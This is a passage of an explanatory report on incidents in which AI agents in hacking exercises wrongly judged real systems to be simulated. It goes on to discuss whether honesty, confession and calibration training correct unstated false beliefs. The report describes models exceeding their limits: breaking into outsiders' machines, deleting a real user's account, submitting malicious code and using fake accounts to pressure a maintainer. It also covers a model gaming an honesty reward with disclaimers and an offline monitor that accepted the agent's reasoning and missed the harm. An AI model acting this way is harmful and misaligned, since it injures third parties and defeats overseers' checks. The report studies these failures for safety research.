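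### A research model that checked and got it wrong

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, tried harder to find out where it was. Its assigned target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and while looking for it, the model reached the public internet. It ran tests and reasoned for about 50,000 tokens, then concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It assumed neighbouring systems were targets for other contestants and broke into one. Later, it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

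The research model's reading of the evidence was biased, though less than Mythos 5's. A separate copy of the model judged that 66% of the evidence from this period pointed to the real internet. The original had labelled 31% as real, 38% as simulated and 24% as ambiguous, and took no position on the rest. The research model differed from Mythos 5 partly because it was actively debating the question, which Mythos 5 hardly did. In 75% of Anthropic's replays of the deliberation, the model concluded that it was in a simulation, so the original conclusion was not a fluke.

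In July, Anthropic cited this model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism. But one run was weak evidence. When the investigators re-ran the model from the same point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. They then changed the context, or wrote the start of the model's next stretch of reasoning themselves.

| Change at the point where the model had originally stopped | Backed off within ten actions |
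|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| The company's name and other details made to look fake | 0% |
| A neutral opening to the model's reasoning | 14% |
| An opening stating that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| An opening stating that the situation is real | 100% |

If the model had a 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, independent of earlier ones, it would stop within 200 actions about 68% of the time. If the context that kept it going once kept it going again, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

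The last two rows are good evidence that this model's behaviour depended on what its reasoning treated as true, but they don't show what it believed in the original run, because the investigators supplied the belief. Other results are consistent with the model sincerely but wrongly believing that the internet was simulated. When the investigators offered it a way to abandon the exercise without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of finding its target gone. Its activations showed little sign of a hidden belief that the internet was real, except at one point, when the model seemed to be constructing reasons to continue after establishing that its connection was real.

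The model also admitted at least some bias in every answer, and in 28% of answers it went on to conclude that the environment was real. But the question included the accusation that the model accepted evidence of simulation and explained away evidence of reality. Models often agree with confident accusations, so these admissions are weaker evidence than the comparison of the model's labels with those of a fresh copy.

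### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 tried to break into its fictional target for about 1,800 actions and failed. It then found a real company with nearly the same name, downloaded the company's user data and deleted a user account. The model wrote that the website and its users were real. It also wrote that the company was part of the exercise, because the site was reachable from the exercise network and the names matched.

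Claude hardly ever wrote about whether the company had agreed to the attack. In replays of key moments, it questioned who owned the system or who had authorised the attack in only 1.5% of its reasoning. Its assumption that it had permission is therefore the closest thing in these incidents to an unstated false belief. The assumption was false because the company had nothing to do with the exercise. Deleting a real user's account made sense only if someone had allowed it.

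Anthropic tested the assumption by adding one piece of information to the transcript and resampling:

| Added information | Only read pages or data | Changed data, tried to bypass a login or scanned the system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| A banner on the company's system saying that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% |
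| A message from the user prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Information about permission made a large difference, but more proof that the company was real made no clear difference. This is what one would expect if the model already believed the company was real. However, the banner and the message both contained prohibitions as well as facts, so the model may have obeyed them without revising any belief. A cleaner test would be to tell the model only that the company had never heard of the exercise.

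It is also uncertain whether Opus 4.7 believed that it had permission or never considered the matter. When asked, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had authorisation. Asked what the system was, it gave an average probability of 47% to a real company that had made an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to something built for the exercise and 25% to an unrelated company. When the investigators then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not. Since the model gave up the belief as soon as it was asked for the source, it may have formed that belief only when the investigators first asked about it.

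As with orders-tmp, the distinction affects the fix. A clear list of the systems in scope could correct a false belief, but a model that does not think about permission must also be made to check the list. None of the prompts in these incidents defined which systems were in scope.

The fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, resembles this one. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but a fault in the testing software prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into a third party's machine and read personal information. It never called the environment simulated in its reasoning, and in 87% of that reasoning it treated the systems it was attacking as connected with the exercise. It never questioned whether it was authorised. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than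 the others.

### Repeating the incidents in a simulation

A few runs can't show how common such behaviour is, so Anthropic built exercises on a realistic but artificial internet, which models could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

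In 76% of the harmful Mythos 5 runs, the model treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but described the people or accounts it met as bots or actors. It never caused severe harm after writing that both were real. The newer models also acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was fake.

These replications measure how models behave when they think nobody will be hurt, but they are poor tests of false belief because that belief was true. Anthropic acknowledges this problem, and adds that the program running the simulation is meant to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates of such behaviour are probably higher than in a fixed environment. Replaying the original transcript avoids part of the problem, since most of its contents came from the real internet. At action 67 of the Mythos 5 transcript, Mythos 5 declined the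 next step about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time. But the newer models were continuing another model's plan, which may have been easier to abandon than one of their own.

### The monitor that accepted the explanation

Anthropic also ran the three main transcripts through its monitoring systems. One of these, an offline monitor, is a language model that reads transcripts afterwards and flags sabotage or extreme recklessness. It flagged about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript. Mythos 5 had repeatedly described the internet as simulated in its reasoning, and the monitor accepted this and classed the activity as permitted. When the investigators removed the reasoning and left the messages, commands and outputs, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

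A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can thus adopt its false belief, whether or not the agent is sincere. But hiding the reasoning would have made the monitor miss the research model's incident, which it caught only because the model noticed and described the harm it had caused. The model's commands and their outputs raised no alarm. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigating if either run raised an alarm, would have caught both cases but produced more false alarms.

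Monitors that judge each action before it happens depended less on the model's account. The classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. It would have blocked only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that transcript looked more like an ordinary exercise and the classifier had instructions to allow those. Anthropic says its newer blocking monitors, built to detect escapes from test environments, catch these behaviours reliably.

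### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar problem in its own tests in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

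AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so a false assurance that it had none is unlikely to explain why it treated the maintainer as an invented "persona". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI's researchers were not yet sure when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. Ciaran Martin, founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in this summer's incidents was a lack of monitoring.

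AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis on 23 October. In AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started with the summary that a compaction would produce just before the model submitted the malicious code. They edited the summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test, and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another model simulating the results of its commands, or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

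With about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of scope, but even with 16 edits it attacked in every sample. The researchers then added a section with the instruction "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples. They note that such an instruction would normally come from a user or a system prompt rather than a summary. The summary also contained the model's earlier plan, and in its reasoning in one of the three samples, the model tried to reconcile the contradictory statements.

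Six of the seven models the researchers tested, from Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap between words and actions in just three models, Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

These models may have known that they would hurt someone and gone ahead, or they may have had the relevant facts but drawn that conclusion only when a question required it. The attacking runs offer some support for the second possibility, because the models explicitly reasoned about harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of those runs, depending on the model. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the information about training needed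 to test this.

They also listed 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid, and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model. One was that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for Claude, but human programmers who use Claude also have such files. Every invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random carelessness should produce some bad arguments on the other side, so this suggests bias. The evidence is weakened because they may have missed bad arguments that the maintainer was human, since he really was human and a bad argument is harder to recognise when its conclusion is true.

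### Where the two investigations disagree

Telling Mythos 5 the truth stopped the original plan every time in Anthropic's September experiment, which used one plain line, but never in AISI's, which tried 16 edits. The experiments used different incidents. Anthropic also put its line in the latest output, where its own tests suggest a warning has the most effect, while AISI put its edits in a long summary. Putting the same sentence in both places in both transcripts would show whether position explains the difference.

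They also differ on why newer models behave better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the two explanations as improved training and awareness of being evaluated. In September, Anthropic favoured changes in training. Järviniemi and colleagues think the improvement in the still newer Claude Opus 5.5 may come partly from its suspicion that someone is testing its alignment. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in a separate set of simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

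Investigators can easily confuse a model's belief that the people it meets are fake with a belief that someone is grading its conduct. The first gives the model less reason to hold back, and the second gives it more. An investigator who records both as "evaluation awareness" could find that it makes attacks more likely in one experiment and less likely in another. To separate the two, the investigator has to ask about each, or change one while keeping the other fixed, for example by telling the model that its targets are artificial but that nobody will review the run.

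The dispute could affect how seriously evaluators take attacks in simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating these attacks as important evidence even if a model attacks only when it thinks its surroundings are fake, because Mythos 5 also claimed that real people were fake.

METR, an independent evaluation organisation, is to review both sets of incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. This access lasts for an initial eight weeks, which the two can extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. In October it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but that review covers the company's August risk report and is based only on that report.

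## Whether honesty training reaches errors that are never stated

Investigating silent false beliefs one accident at a time is slow, so a developer would rather train models that have fewer of them. Developers already train models to be honest, and an honest agent might seem less likely to make hidden mistakes. A short argument says otherwise:

1. Honesty training scores statements, by comparing what a model writes with what it believes or did.
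2. An agent with a silent false belief writes nothing about it. If someone asks, it sincerely states the belief.
3. Silence gives the training nothing to score, and a sincere statement earns full reward.
4. So nothing in the score pushes the belief towards the truth.

The agent that deleted orders-tmp fits each step of the argument. It wrote only "Cleaning up", and if asked, it would probably have said in good faith that the database was a test copy. However, the conclusion covers only what the score rewards directly. Training can also change behaviour that nobody scored, and the premises hold better for some kinds of training than for others.

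### Four things a reward can measure

People use "honesty" for at least four kinds of training. The table shows how each would treat an agent that sincerely believes orders-tmp is a test copy.

| What the training rewards | The agent writes only "Cleaning up" | The agent adds "orders-tmp is a test copy" |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that match the model's beliefs | Nothing to score | Full reward |
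| Statements that match the facts | Nothing to score | A penalty |
| Confidence that matches how often the model is right | Nothing to score | A penalty that grows with its confidence |
| Reports that admit misbehaviour | Full reward for reporting none | Full reward for reporting none |

The argument works as it stands for training on the model's own beliefs. Training on facts or confidence discourages the false belief, but only if the agent states it and the grader has information showing that the database is live. Developers have such information about environments they built, but seldom about a customer's server. A grader with this information could also penalise a false report of good conduct.

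### Honest and wrong

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty and accuracy separately. It uses 1,500 propositions with known answers, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. For each one, the researchers wrote a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate the answer, such as drafting a press statement. They also asked neutral questions to find out what the model believes. A language model extracted the answer from each reply, and software compared the answers. The reply to the pressuring prompt counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's neutral answers, and the model counts as inaccurate if those neutral answers contradict the facts.

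Among ten well-known models of the time, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). These models are now old, and Smith and colleagues found that newer ones consider many of the scenarios implausible. But the result shows that honesty and accuracy can move in opposite directions, so a better honesty score is not evidence of fewer false beliefs.

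An agent that wrongly believes orders-tmp is a test copy, and says so under pressure, would count as honest but inaccurate on this test. If it said nothing, it would not count as lying either, because Ren and colleagues deliberately excluded deception by omission. A developer could therefore train a model to a perfect honesty score without correcting the false belief.

One of their two attempts to improve honesty trained small additions to the weights of two Llama 2 models, without scoring any statements. The additions moved the models' activations towards those they have when told to be honest. Honesty rose by 7 percentage points in the smaller model and 13 in the larger. This method is an exception to the first premise, but it gives no reason to expect fewer false beliefs. The researchers found the direction in which to move the activations by contrasting instructions to be honest with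 instructions to be dishonest, and that contrast contains no information about whether a belief is true.

### Confessing to a mistake the model did not notice

Training a model to admit misbehaviour looks more promising, because it covers what the model did as well as what it said. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second report after its answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty. Admitting a violation never lowers the reward for the main answer, so the model has no incentive to hide it.

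In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That percentage is of all answers, including those that followed the instructions, so if half of the answers had broken an instruction, the confessions would have missed about 9% of the violations. The type of violation missed matters more for silent beliefs than the rate. OpenAI found that in almost all of these cases the model was genuinely confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it hadn't realised it had made a mistake.

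OpenAI trained the confessions without labels showing whether the model had really complied. It thinks honesty emerges anyway because a truthful account backed by evidence is easier to produce than a consistent invention. This argument predicts that confessions will miss false beliefs, because the mistaken account is the easier one for an agent that believes it. The agent would list "keep customers' data safe", mark it as done and give a reason it had no cause to doubt. A judge without access to the server would have no grounds to object.

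A confession's explanation could still be useful. In OpenAI's published example, the model explains each verdict, and an agent's explanation might read "orders-tmp was a temporary copy". The confession would then be wrong about the agent's conduct, but it would state the false assumption, so software or a person could check it. However, the confession would come after the deletion, and the agent might have formed the belief only when asked for a report.

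OpenAI also trained a model with a weak grader. The model learned to exploit the grader in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate because reporting the exploit was the easiest way to earn the confession reward. This is good evidence that confessions can reveal what a model knows about its own conduct.

Two other self-reporting methods also depend on the model recognising what it did. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained agents to call a reporting tool whenever they covertly misbehaved. For GPT-4.1, the rate of successful undetected attacks fell from 56% to 6%, and the training carried over to 15 unfamiliar environments. However, an agent that believes it is doing an ordinary clean-up sees nothing to report. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them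 when asked, then tested whether the models would also admit to hidden objectives. A model can admit a factual mistake only if it knows the right answer by the time someone asks.

### Rewarding agents for volunteering assumptions

The second premise is that the agent writes nothing about its belief. A developer could change that by rewarding agents for listing their assumptions before any irreversible command. The agent would then write "orders-tmp is a test copy" while there was still time to check it. None of the studies above trained agents to do this, but related experiments suggest how it could go wrong.

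If the reward depends on how much the agent discloses, the agent may learn to disclose everything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview added more and more disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Partly for that reason, Anthropic discarded three days of training in February 2026. An agent trained this way might list forty assumptions before every deletion, making the one that matters hard to find.

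The reward could instead pay only for assumptions that a program confirms to be false and important. The agent then needs some reward for reporting that it found none, and nobody can easily check that report. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied the same structure with computer code. Their models could call a program correct, which earned a reward *b* without any check. Or they could call it buggy and supply an input that makes it fail, which earned *r* if a checker confirmed the failure. If the checker accepts a share *p* of these inputs, reporting bugs pays better on a buggy program when

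*pr*/*b* > 1.

Below that threshold, models usually learned to bluff by calling buggy programs correct. Above it, no run ended with the model bluffing almost all the time. But when the ratio reached 3, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for saying it has no false assumptions to declare, and its guesses about which assumption is false are right 20% of the time. The reward for a confirmed find must then exceed 5 points, or the agent will learn to declare nothing. If the reward is far higher, the agent will raise false alarms about harmless databases. The right reward also changes as the agent improves. Bottman and Oblomkov used models with at most 3.8 billion parameters, so their figures may not apply to current agents, but a developer can measure *p* for any agent before training it.

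### Beliefs that cost reward and beliefs that pay

Most agent training rewards finished tasks rather than statements, so it can correct a belief that the agent never states. If an agent keeps failing tasks because it deletes databases with temporary-looking names, training favours whatever internal change prevents those failures.

The reward has to depend on the facts. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on logic problems in which the model had to list everything that follows from a set of rules. When the reward came from a checker, the share of correct lists rose from 77% to about 87% during training. A comparison model received the same average reward at random, and its share stayed at 76%. The experiment measured skill at a task rather than belief, but a model's mistaken beliefs about an environment should respond similarly.

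A false belief that rarely lowers the reward gets no such correction. Suppose training uses the earlier payoffs: 10 points for deleting a disposable database, −100 for deleting a live one and 8 for asking first. If fewer than 1.8% of the databases with temporary-looking names in the training environments are live, deleting without asking scores higher on average than asking, so training makes the agent more willing to trust the name. And if the grader measures only free disk space, deleting live databases never lowers the agent's reward.

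Anthropic found a possible case of a belief that was rewarded in training while investigating the causes of the 2026 break-ins. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly tasks that involved operating websites and applications, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. In one, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card because this was "a sandbox anyway". The belief was true, since the surroundings were simulated. Anthropic suggests that training mostly in simulations may bias models towards assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure. The excuse became less common as Mythos 5's training went on, which is evidence against these tasks having steadily rewarded it.

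A developer can apply the same lesson to orders-tmp by including enough live databases with misleading names in training, along with a grader that detects when one is deleted. This training corrects only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to include.

### Doubt without the right answer

Calibration training teaches a model to state how likely it is to be right. This training could prevent a harmful action even if the agent never learns the truth, because an unsure agent has a reason to check.

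*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that calibration does not emerge from rewarding correct answers, so developers have to train for it separately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence *q* with each answer and rewarded it with

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer that is right with probability *p*, the average reward works out as *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². It is highest when *q* equals *p*, and higher for answers that are more likely to be right. If an answer is right 80% of the time, a model that says 80% earns 0.64 on average, and one that claims certainty earns 0.60.

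The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about a set of paragraphs, after removing some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. A model missing those paragraphs is in a similar position to an agent that hasn't opened the configuration file. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37 for a model trained only on correctness and 0.03 with the new reward, at almost the same accuracy. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, the gap was 0.46 with correctness-only training and 0.21 with the new reward.

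If 3% of databases with such names are live, a calibrated agent is 97% sure that orders-tmp is disposable. With the payoffs above, it needs to be 98% sure to delete without asking, so it asks. It still wrongly thinks that orders-tmp is probably disposable, but because it asks first, the mistake doesn't destroy anything. Nobody has to identify the assumption in advance, because an agent can state how confident it is that the whole clean-up will do no harm.

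This depends on small differences near certainty, where stated confidence is coarse. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reports that models state only a handful of different confidence values in practice. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that these values stay concentrated throughout training even when the reward penalises miscalibration. It also found that first training the model on examples with a wider range of confidence values improved the results of five calibration methods. An agent that can say only 95% or 99% would either always ask about such databases or never ask.

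The agent must also act on its doubt. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that models kept answering exam questions when their own stated confidence didn't justify the risk. Damani and colleagues tested models on question answering and mathematics, so their results don't show whether a better calibrated agent opens the configuration file more often.

### Training how a model weighs evidence

Another possible approach is to improve how an agent forms beliefs from evidence. After the break-ins, Anthropic built 12 simulated scenarios that led its models to reason in biased ways, such as explaining away signs that a target was real. It ran each scenario five times per model, and another model scored the reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better.

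| Model | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Opus 4.8 | About 5 to 7 | About 4.5 to 5.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1 | 2.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 | 1.6 |

Anthropic did not track this bias while training the models, so it regards the improvement as a side effect of other changes. To look for a cause, it resumed training from a point midway through Mythos 5's training, where the median score was 6, and added more alignment environments. This lowered the median to 2, compared with 4 for the finished Mythos 5. In one type of alignment environment, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model is rewarded only if it accepts failure without trying to get round the obstacle.

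The environments may not explain the whole difference, because training for the finished Mythos 5 also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. An agent that loses reward for asking whether orders-tmp is needed has another reason to assume it isn't. Anthropic chose this version partly because employees found it much more usable, and now thinks leaving out the alignment environments was a mistake.

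These results concern how models weigh evidence, not whether they report their conclusions honestly. A model can talk itself into a convenient conclusion and then state it sincerely. Howe and Carroll (2025) make the same distinction in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, noting that a chain of thought can faithfully record motivated reasoning. An honesty score would not penalise that record. The obstacle tasks reward stopping, so the model has less to gain from persuading itself that it is allowed to continue.

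One reason for caution about the trend is that Anthropic chose the scenarios because they had elicited the bias from Mythos 5 and other production models, which could make models outside that selection look better by comparison. The scores also come from written reasoning, so they would miss a bias that doesn't appear in the text. The orders-tmp agent may never have weighed any evidence, and training that removes bad arguments does little to correct an assumption that the agent never argued for.

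### Whether training moves the text away from the belief

Honesty training could even make unstated beliefs harder to find, if it changes what a model writes without changing what it believes. The chain of thought is already an incomplete guide to those beliefs. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a model that answered "no" to two geographical questions whose correct answers are opposite. To defend the second "no", it argued that "south of" is not meaningful for places on different continents. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

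Timing gives more direct evidence. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with a monitor that read the written reasoning of two large open models. On easy questions that mainly required recall, the probes could identify the final answer far earlier than the monitor. On hard multi-step questions, the text looked much more like genuine reasoning. Backtracking and similar moments occurred almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large change of belief. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found similar mismatches in nine smaller open models, most often reasoning that continued after the model had settled on an answer.

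*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. Assumptions like the one about orders-tmp may not appear in the reasoning, because a model needs no written steps to get from "tmp" to "disposable" and can make that judgement before the reasoning starts. More capable models may leave more steps out. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought and can do much more without one.

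None of this shows that honesty training is to blame. The clearest danger comes from rewarding or penalising the reasoning text itself. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content can teach a model to hide its intentions rather than change its behaviour. Anthropic tries to avoid such training for this reason, but found in 2026 that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs.

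Other rewards can change the reasoning indirectly. Howe and Carroll trained a small Llama model to make certain choices, such as taking a small payoff now over a larger one later, and instructed it to do the opposite. As training progressed, the model followed the instructions less often and increasingly twisted them to justify the trained choice. This happened in all five settings, and the reasoning could lead a small monitor to approve violations it would otherwise have caught.

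Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments raise the possibility that training what a model says also changes what it believes. In their logic problems, the model had to say whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules, and some rewards taught it to say yes even when the conclusion didn't follow. They had trained a probe beforehand, and they applied it to ten of the resulting models. The probe still ranked true cases above false ones, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99, but with its original cutoff it classified 55% to 98% of the false cases as true. Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the models still represented the truth and were bluffing. The shift in the probe's scores would also fit models that had partly come to represent the false answer as true. If so, a badly designed reward for statements could create false beliefs as well as false statements.

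In OpenAI's experiment with the weak grader, by contrast, the model's confessions became more accurate as training went on. This may be because confessing was the easiest way to earn the confession reward, whereas bluffing was the more reliable way to earn Bottman and Oblomkov's reward. But a model that makes accurate statements may still act on errors. Järviniemi and colleagues suggested that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long tasks. If so, a model could learn to say correctly that a temporary-looking name is not proof that something is temporary, yet still trust such a name during a clean-up.

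### An experiment that would settle more of this

None of these studies measured unstated false beliefs before and after honesty training. An experiment could do so by continuing to train copies of one partly trained model, each with a different method: confessions, a calibration reward, checked rewards for volunteered assumptions, or task rewards in environments that include misleading evidence. A control copy would get the same amount of ordinary training.

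The researchers would then run each model on servers where they have planted misleading evidence, such as a live database called orders-tmp. They should also include kinds of mistake absent from the training, such as a command with an unexpected side effect. To find out what an agent believed, they would copy each run and give the copies other tasks. They should not rely on confessions or stated confidence, because the training changed those.

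The total number of harmful actions would not be enough to tell whether training had made false beliefs rarer or only made them visible. The invented figures below show how the two outcomes would differ over 400 runs.

| Model | Acts on a false belief without stating it | States the false belief first, then acts on it | Does not act on a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 160 | 40 | 200 |
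| If training only makes beliefs visible | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| If training corrects beliefs | 70 | 20 | 310 |

If the argument is right, confession training should leave the values in the last column unchanged. It might increase the number of stated beliefs if practice explaining its conduct leads the agent to write down more of its assumptions beforehand. Calibration training should raise the values in the last column only if the agent acts on its doubts, so the researchers should also count how often it opens the configuration file or asks.

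The same models also need to be tested on servers where every name is accurate. An agent that questions every deletion would do well on the misleading servers but be useless on the others, and one that attaches a disclaimer to every command would appear to have stated all its beliefs. Each kind of training also needs several independent training runs. With 400 test runs per model, a fall from 160 silent errors to 120 would be about three times its standard error. But Bottman and Oblomkov found that training runs close to their threshold could end in opposite outcomes when only the random seed differed, and more testing of a single trained model would not reveal that variation.
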